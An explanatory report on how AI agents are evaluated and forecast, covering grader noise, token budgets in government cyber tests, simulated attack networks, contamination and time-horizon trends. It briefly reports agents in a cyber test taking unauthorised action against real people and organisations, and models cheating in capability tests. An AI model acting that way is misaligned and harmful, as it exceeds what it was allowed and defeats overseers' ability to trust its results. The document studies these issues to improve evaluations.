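More runs can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Dong and colleagues examined the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified's official leaderboard in September 2026, using stricter tests from an earlier project. These tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing patches, with a median of 17.7%. The differences in rejection rates shift agents' scores by about 2 points relative to one another, while neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

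Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had not been identical. Randomly deleting the same share of passes reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. The correction did make it easier to separate the leading agents from the rest. Before it, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards the leading group had five.

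Language-model graders can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the judge for MCP-Atlas, a 500-task benchmark, gave different verdicts on 72 tasks when it scored identical input twice. Repeated grading would average out these changes, but it would not fix the errors on 47 tasks where the judge rejected correct paraphrases.

Dong and colleagues propose replacing pass or fail with a graded score where a task has a measurable goal, such as speed. An invalid answer scores 0. A valid one with result J scores

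log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is a strong reference, such as an expert's. If the expert makes a program 4 times faster than the baseline, an agent that makes it 2 times faster scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 8 times faster scores 1.5. A pass mark at the expert's level would treat the last two as equal. Cost stays on a separate axis.

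On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top ten agents were statistically tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. The graded score divided them into three groups. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newer models a little, but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task. In the $115 experiment, three models tied on passes, but on one task Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times faster.

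Over that whole experiment, the graded score separated only one more pair of models than pass or fail did, and on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it separated the top agents less well. Graded scoring also requires tasks with a quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled does. To separate agents on bug repair, an organiser needs stricter tests, more tasks and more runs. Until the organiser can pay for them, the leaderboard can list tied agents as a group instead of ranking them from first to tenth.

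## Setting the budget in dangerous-capability tests

Separating tied agents matters much less when the question is whether a model is dangerous. A government worried that criminals will use a new model to break into company networks needs to know whether the model can do this at all, how often it succeeds, and how much it would cost a determined attacker. It doesn't need to rank the model against its rivals.

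A buyer with a sensible price in mind has no use for an agent that needs $500 of computing to solve a task. But an attacker may expect to gain far more than that from one success and can keep paying until the agent succeeds. If a safety evaluator stops every run at $5, the agent will score zero and look harmless.

Attackers can also improve an agent rather than run it for longer. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a paper on simulated networks, cites earlier work in which adversaries raised an agent's capability by over 40% within a fixed compute budget.

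An evaluator can serve both buyers and safety officials by reporting success as a curve over spending. Buyers can find the score at their own budget, and officials can look at the high end to see what a well-funded attacker could do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the low end also matters for safety, because it indicates what people with little money could do. More people could misuse a model that succeeds 60% of the time at $5 than one that needs $500 to reach 60%, but a test run only at $500 could give both the same score.

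### Cyber tests at 50 million tokens

The best evidence that tight caps hide dangerous abilities comes from results published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Irregular, a security company. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the record of earlier steps when it grew too long.

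According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget in that example doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points.

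These runs cost AISI only about $10 each on average and never more than $60, while Irregular paid up to $20 for most hard tasks and nearly $100 for a few. Most of the expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 a run, testing one model five times on 71 tasks would cost $3,550. A government can afford that, but the expense adds up over many models.

AISI noted that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and it warned that the pattern might not hold outside hacking.

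### The same method on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI examined other fields in June 2026, testing three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions. They gave all six models the same simple scaffold and ran each task ten times. In five of the runs, the scaffold marked each submitted answer right or wrong, and in the other five it only confirmed receipt. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run.

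The table compares scores at the largest budget that published tests typically allow with scores at the study's own cap. Budgets are in tokens per run.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget | Cap in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
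| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The paper also used earlier AISI data for two cyber benchmarks: a set of 71 short hacking tasks, capped at 50 million tokens, and a simulated company network called The Last Ones, capped at 100 million.

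AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains on these benchmarks look negligible in the table because it starts from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already made most of their gains. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed those gains.

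On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. A tight cap is therefore especially misleading in hacking tests, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model didn't know which one. This any-of-k scoring gave higher results on most benchmarks than counting only the first or last answer. The rule is reasonable for hacking, since getting into a system confirms the answer, but it would overstate the danger of a model that gives harmful advice the user can't check.

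### Has the curve really flattened?

If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on the capability ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where y is the percentage of runs that have succeeded within a given number of tokens. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a curve as flat if g is below 1, which means that the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

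By this standard, none of the ten models had levelled off on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and none of the six tested on Terminal-Bench had levelled off at 10 million. On The Last Ones, two of the five models had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps.

A single late success can change the test's result. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs, each success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 percentage points, so the curve counts as flat after one late success and rising after two. On a small benchmark, a lack of late successes proves little. If 5% of runs on 12 problems would succeed in the second half of the budget, an evaluator who made 60 independent runs would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of seeing no late successes. Evaluators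 should therefore publish the number of late successes next to g.

A curve can also flatten because the agent stops producing new answers. The study ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This rule ended 92% of the runs without feedback on SWE-bench Pro and all of them on HealthBench. A higher cap would have had almost no effect on those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have changed their results.

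A model's score can level off as the budget for a single run grows, but still improve when that budget is divided among several runs. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of dividing one run's budget among ten separate runs. On HealthBench, this raised the chance that at least one answer would beat the median score from 50% to 78%, though someone would still have to pick out the good answer, which a patient asking for advice can't easily do. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate from 66% to 72%. On FrontierMath, some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A test meant to find the most a model can do should therefore try both approaches.

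### Simulated networks

Short hacking tasks test one skill at a time, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on two ranges. One simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily as the researchers multiplied the budget, and they saw no plateau.

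AISI estimates that the company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped each run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete it, however many runs they did.

Newer models then began to finish it regularly. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. At a 30% rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

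That calculation assumes that failure costs the attacker only money. Both ranges were small and undefended, and the agent started with access to the network. AISI acknowledges that its ranges at the time also did not penalize the agent for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt might warn the defenders and make the next one harder. Allowing retries in a range can therefore overstate the danger, even though a tight budget understates it.

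In December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These are the costs and times given by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

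| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 50% instead of 100%, and GPT-6 Astra would have scored less than that. Twelve successes in a row don't rule out occasional failures, since a model that fails one time in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Readers also need to know whether any unfinished GPT-6 Astra runs ended because of an outage or because the agent ran out of time.

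AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. AISI has explained elsewhere that it does this to measure the most a model can do. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence that these models can get through a well-configured network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could do so while staff were watching for intruders.

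Another tester, Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The two testers used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. The difference matters because OpenAI defines its highest danger level, Critical, partly by whether a model can attack hardened targets without human help. If both testers plotted success against spending, readers could at least see whether budgets explain part of the difference.

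### Running the test

The highest cap should depend on the attacker and the task. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled human would need. As a rough guide, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. AISI's fitted curve is less steep than these round numbers imply, so they are only a starting point. Because longer tasks need more tokens, a uniform cap is risky, since it cuts off the longest tasks first.

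With the caps chosen, an evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Run every task several times at the highest cap, and record the tokens and dollars used up to the moment of success. AISI's researchers used five runs per task. More runs are worthwhile where results vary most, and AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that helps decide when to stop.
2. Work out the results at lower caps from the same records. A run that succeeds after 12 million tokens is a failure at a cap of 10 million and a success at 25 million. If the scaffold tells the agent its budget, each cap needs its own runs, because the agent may pace itself differently.
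3. Calculate the success rate and the cost per success (all spending divided by the number of successes) at each cap.
4. Check whether the curve has flattened and whether the runs actually used the budget. If the curve is still rising, raise the cap or label the score a lower bound.
5. Spend the same total on several shorter runs, and try at least one better scaffold.

The figures below are invented, for five runs on each of 40 hard tasks at 20 cents per million tokens.

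| Cap per run | Successes in 200 runs | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 4 | $80 | $20 | |
| 10 million | 30 | $372 | $12 | $11 |
| 25 million | 44 | $860 | $20 | $35 |
| 50 million | 52 | $1,618 | $31 | $95 |

As the cap increases, the cost per success first falls and then rises, which also happened in AISI's and Irregular's data. At a very low cap, almost every run ends too soon, and at a high one, a lot of money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the cap with the lowest cost per success, to estimate capability without overspending. Here that cap is 10 million tokens, which would suit a buyer but is too low for a danger test. It misses 22 of the 52 successes, and an attacker who values a success at more than $95 would keep paying. The success rate was still rising at 50 million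 tokens. The second half of the budget added 4 points, so g is about 13.

An evaluator who runs out of money before the curve flattens can extrapolate it. If AISI's hypothetical model kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling, it would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens. This is only a guess, because the curve could flatten just beyond the last measurement. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones and on defining a "minimum informative budget", above which a model stops reaching harder tasks.

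Long runs with few restrictions are also risky. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model providers' safety filters. Evaluators should make sure that an agent can't leave the test environment before raising its budget.

### The same result a year later

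An attack that costs too much for most criminals today may soon be cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year.

The rate also helps evaluators set a spending cap. To estimate what an attacker with $100 might be able to do a year from now, they can test today's model with $1,300. They need to look further ahead when a decision is irreversible, such as releasing a model's weights publicly.

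The 13-fold figure is an average, and other estimates give quite different answers:

| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | $1,000 result after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | $77 |
| The same study, when a score is first reached | 75-fold | $13 |
| The same study, two years later | 4.7-fold | $213 |
| MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 24.5-fold | $41 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.23-fold | $310 |

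*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the last two rates, which are estimates by Erol and colleagues. For two mathematics tests measured by the same team, costs differ more than sevenfold after one year.

Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. None involved hacking, and Roodman and Bye warn readers not to treat the numbers as exact. An attack that takes an agent 15 hours also needs servers and perhaps human supervision, which won't get cheaper at the same rate. Contamination may also account for part of the fall in cost. In one of their examples, GPQA Diamond, the cost of scoring 75% fell 725-fold in under 18 months. Its questions have been public since 2023, so small, cheap models may have learned some of the answers in training, which would not help them attack an unfamiliar network.

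In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 2.6 times lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and both models came out in the same autumn. That is a faster decline than 13-fold per year, but one pair of models on one network isn't enough to establish a trend.

A lower price matters only to attackers who can get a model without its safeguards, either by defeating them or by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. The Decoder described the cost of the two open-weight models as a fraction of the closed models'.

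### Private danger tests

Many hacking tests use the format, and often the tasks, of capture-the-flag competitions, in which people solve security puzzles and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. Competitors often publish explanations of their solutions. These explanations can end up in a model's training data, or the model can find them during a run.

Leaked solutions make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a tight budget cap makes it look safer than it is. An evaluator can't rely on the two errors to cancel out.

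New tasks can reveal when a high score depends on familiarity with old ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's article on that model's launch results, reports that the model scored 100% on a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from security flaws of the previous three months. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain some of that gap. But the new tasks may also be harder, since OpenAI used the new version because the old one could no longer distinguish between models. Running reference agents on both versions would help separate the two explanations.

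AISI and Irregular used private tasks for their March experiment, so leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the late successes. Keeping such tasks private is also safer, because a published task with a working solution could teach people how to attack real systems.

The drawback is that outsiders can't examine the evidence. If the March experiment used about as many tasks as the 71 in the later paper, then 8% is only about six tasks. Outsiders can't judge whether those six represent serious attacks or were slow for some trivial reason, such as a tool that kept failing. They also can't look for the kinds of faults that OpenAI and others found in public coding benchmarks, or check AISI's estimates of how long a human would need.

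Readers also can't inspect the run records. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. If an agent succeeds through a flaw in the test environment, its success is weak evidence of what it could do on real networks, and readers have to trust AISI to find and exclude such runs. They also depended on AISI to learn of the setup error in Zero Energy.

Independent testers can make up for some of this without revealing any tasks. Irregular's private tasks showed the same benefit from larger budgets as AISI's, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. For Zero Energy, AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Outside experts could also check a random sample of successful runs in confidence.

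An official tester can publish the number of tasks and runs with every result, along with each cap and the success rate at it, the number of late successes, the cost per success, which runs were excluded and why, known setup errors, and who reviewed the tasks. None of these details would help an attacker or reveal a task.

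## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from benchmark trends

A dangerous-capability test measures what one model can do when it is tested. Governments also want to know how soon a later model will be able to do something more dangerous, because laws and defences take time to prepare. Forecasters usually turn each model's scores into a single number, fit a trend to those numbers, and extend it to estimate when models will reach a level that seems dangerous. Errors in the scores therefore lead to errors in the estimated date.

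### From scores to a date

The best-known number of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. It measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from paid professionals in software, machine learning and security. Experts estimate the rest. METR runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

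p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and β is 0.86, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, also found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

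A 50% success rate can include tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The next step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates. If they double at a steady rate, the time until they reach a threshold is

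months = D × log₂(threshold / current horizon),

where D is the doubling time in months. Going from 5 hours to 160 hours, or four working weeks, takes five doublings. With a doubling time of 7 months that is 35 months, and with 4.3 months it is about 22.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original doubling time estimate of 7 months, for models released since 2019, and notes a possible speed-up to 4 months in 2024. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for the trend since 2023. Most of the difference from 7 months comes from starting the trend later. The new tasks made the estimated pace only about 20% faster.

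METR chose a steady doubling because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. A good fit to past models does not guarantee that future models will follow the same trend.

### Running out of long tasks

The method needs tasks that the best agents still fail. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. The expanded set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the horizon of a leading model depends on very few of them. *How to game the METR plot* says that just 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025. It adds that the task topics are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps unintentionally.

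METR (2026) published a review of its own calculations in March. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–11 hours |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | About 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours |

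Replacing a few failures on easy tasks with successes counterintuitively shortens the horizon from 12 hours to 9. Those failures force the fitted curve to slope gently, which raises its predictions for long tasks. Without them, the curve can fall steeply and match the long-task results better.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, and the true effect could be anything from zero to a 60% reduction.

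Removing the public tasks cut the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, five of which are in METR's suite. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The shortage of tasks affected a danger assessment in June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's mistakes in the tests and partly on background information, some of it from Anthropic.

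In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the trend for work that a computer can grade, but a forecast for research as a whole also depends on judgment, which is harder to score.

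### Errors of level and errors of slope

If a test understates every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend has the right slope but the wrong level, and every forecast date is wrong by the same number of months. If the factor changes over time, the slope is wrong as well, and the error in the date grows with the distance to the threshold.

Tight token budgets make forecasts underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the 80% time horizon of frontier models on its short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. That sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. The higher cap also helped newer models more than older ones, which made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper.

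A 60% steeper trend would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. AISI fitted the 4.7 months to a longer period, so the combination is only an illustration. These are the months until an 80% horizon of 160 hours:

| Horizon today | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 | 19 |
| 14 hours | 17 | 10 |

A forecaster would expect the threshold in two and a half years using only the low-cap results, or in ten months using only the high-cap results. Neither cap is right for every attacker. If token prices fall, an attacker with a fixed budget can afford a higher cap each year, so the horizon available to that attacker may grow faster than either trend.

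Leaked tasks make forecasts too early. Suppose leakage doesn't affect measured horizons at the start of a 24-month period but doubles them by the end. If the true horizon doubles every 6 months, it doubles four times in that period, while the measured horizon doubles five times. The measured doubling time is therefore 24 / 5 = 4.8 months. If the true horizon is now 4 hours, it will reach a 128-hour threshold in 30 months, but a forecaster who measures an 8-hour horizon and a 4.8-month doubling time will expect that in about 19 months. If leakage had doubled every model's measured horizon, the forecast would have been only 6 months early.

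METR found an error of this mixed kind in its own work. A technical setting meant to keep the fitted curves stable had raised the estimated horizons of recent models by up to a quarter and lowered those of weak ones. This made the trend slightly too steep until METR corrected it in March 2026.

When progress is fast, errors that shift all models' results by the same factor matter less than they seem to. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or about four months of progress. Errors that affect new models differently from old ones are more worrying because they change the slope of the trend. The most useful checks are to refit the trend on private tasks alone and at a higher budget, with the old models rerun under the same conditions as the new ones.

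### Are longer horizons becoming unaffordable?

A forecast that agents will soon do a month's work is less alarming if that work will cost more than a month's wages. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this might be happening. METR lets its agents spend freely to find their best performance, so its total costs don't show how much money is needed to reach a given time horizon.

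Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as its spending limit per task rises. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives the cost of work that would take a human an hour. Each model has a "sweet spot", where this cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending adds only 1% to the horizon. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its plateau. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with about $120 for a human engineer.

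Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical uses of agents to fall further behind METR's trend. But the chart covers few models, and METR seems to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older, expensive model. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date.

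A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it divided the cost of successful runs on tasks near the model's 50% horizon by what a human would charge for the same task. This ratio was typically about 3% for current frontier models and did not trend upward across successive models.

The two methods give different figures because a spending limit has to cover the most expensive success that counts towards the horizon. Suppose an agent costs $4 for each hour a task would take a human, and it sometimes finishes four-hour tasks, for $16 each. Those long successes help raise its 50% horizon to 1.6 hours, so it needs a $16 limit to reach that horizon. Ord's method divides $16 by 1.6 and gets $10 per human hour, though no run cost more than $4 per human hour. In METR's data, GPT-5's typical success on a task of one to two hours cost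 $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of over $10.

The reply's estimate of 3% of the human price is too low for finished work because it leaves out failed attempts. At a 50% success rate, with failures costing as much as successes, the figure doubles to 6%. If a person also spends a tenth of the normal working time checking each attempt, each success costs (3% + 10%) / 0.5, or 26% of the human price. The estimate also relies on a guess about the split between input and output tokens, and agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

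Its best evidence is an estimate of the longest task that each model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set share of the human cost. Successes that exceed the limit count as failures, which avoids some of these problems. This "affordable" horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was 1/32 of the human cost or there was no limit, though the strictest limits excluded some models from the trend.

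AISI's comparison of task length and token use also supports the reply. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour stayed level or fell. The reply therefore has the stronger case on the price of running agents. Ord's question is still useful for forecasting danger, because a capability that only a government can afford at first may later reach ordinary criminals.

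### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that includes cost from the start. It is the budget up to which an agent achieves more for the money than a human, and beyond which the human achieves more. METR designed it to help estimate how much AI could speed up AI research. Many people fear that such a speedup could quickly produce models that nobody has learned to control.

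The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It concluded that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

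METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the final programs again, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

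The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models' ranking reverses at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the $10,000 that METR describes as its limit for one run, so it may be an extrapolation.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the agents' spending because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 powerful processors. The human figure excludes computing costs, but the two contributors spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records. A more economical scaffold would reduce the agents' costs, but METR doubts it would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had slowed sharply.

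The test also shows a good use of dated tasks. METR first started the agents from a record set in 2024, but Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those results, moved the starting point to March 2026, and confirmed that no model could name any later records.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test omitted the newest models of the time, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The $3,300 figure was therefore already out of date as an estimate of the frontier. If a future agent is better value than humans at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the measure will no longer apply.

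Forecasts from benchmark trends also leave out people working with AI, which is how most research happens. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps someone who would otherwise work without AI.

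### How earlier forecasts turned out

The most direct test of these methods is to compare old forecasts with what happened. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores for January 2026 by fitting a straight line from release dates to Chatbot Arena ratings, then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores. When they tried the method on past data from 38 models, its typical error was about 10 percentage points, though some test periods were only two months long.

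One forecast was for a simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run, and another was for the best public agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

Epoch AI reports the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 people who had answered a survey about a year earlier:

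| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on software repair and 16 points too low on hacking, the skill most relevant to danger. The survey's forecasts were also too high on software repair and too low on hacking. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, but agents did so about a year earlier. That date was within the forecast's 95% interval, which was very wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033.

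Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were based mostly on models from before reasoning models became common. More recent forecasts have also predicted growth that was too slow. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Over two years, the earlier rate implies 8-fold growth and the later rate 34-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

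Another forecast was out of date within months. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this length at probably 15 to 40 minutes for that model in September 2026.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions by different groups. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

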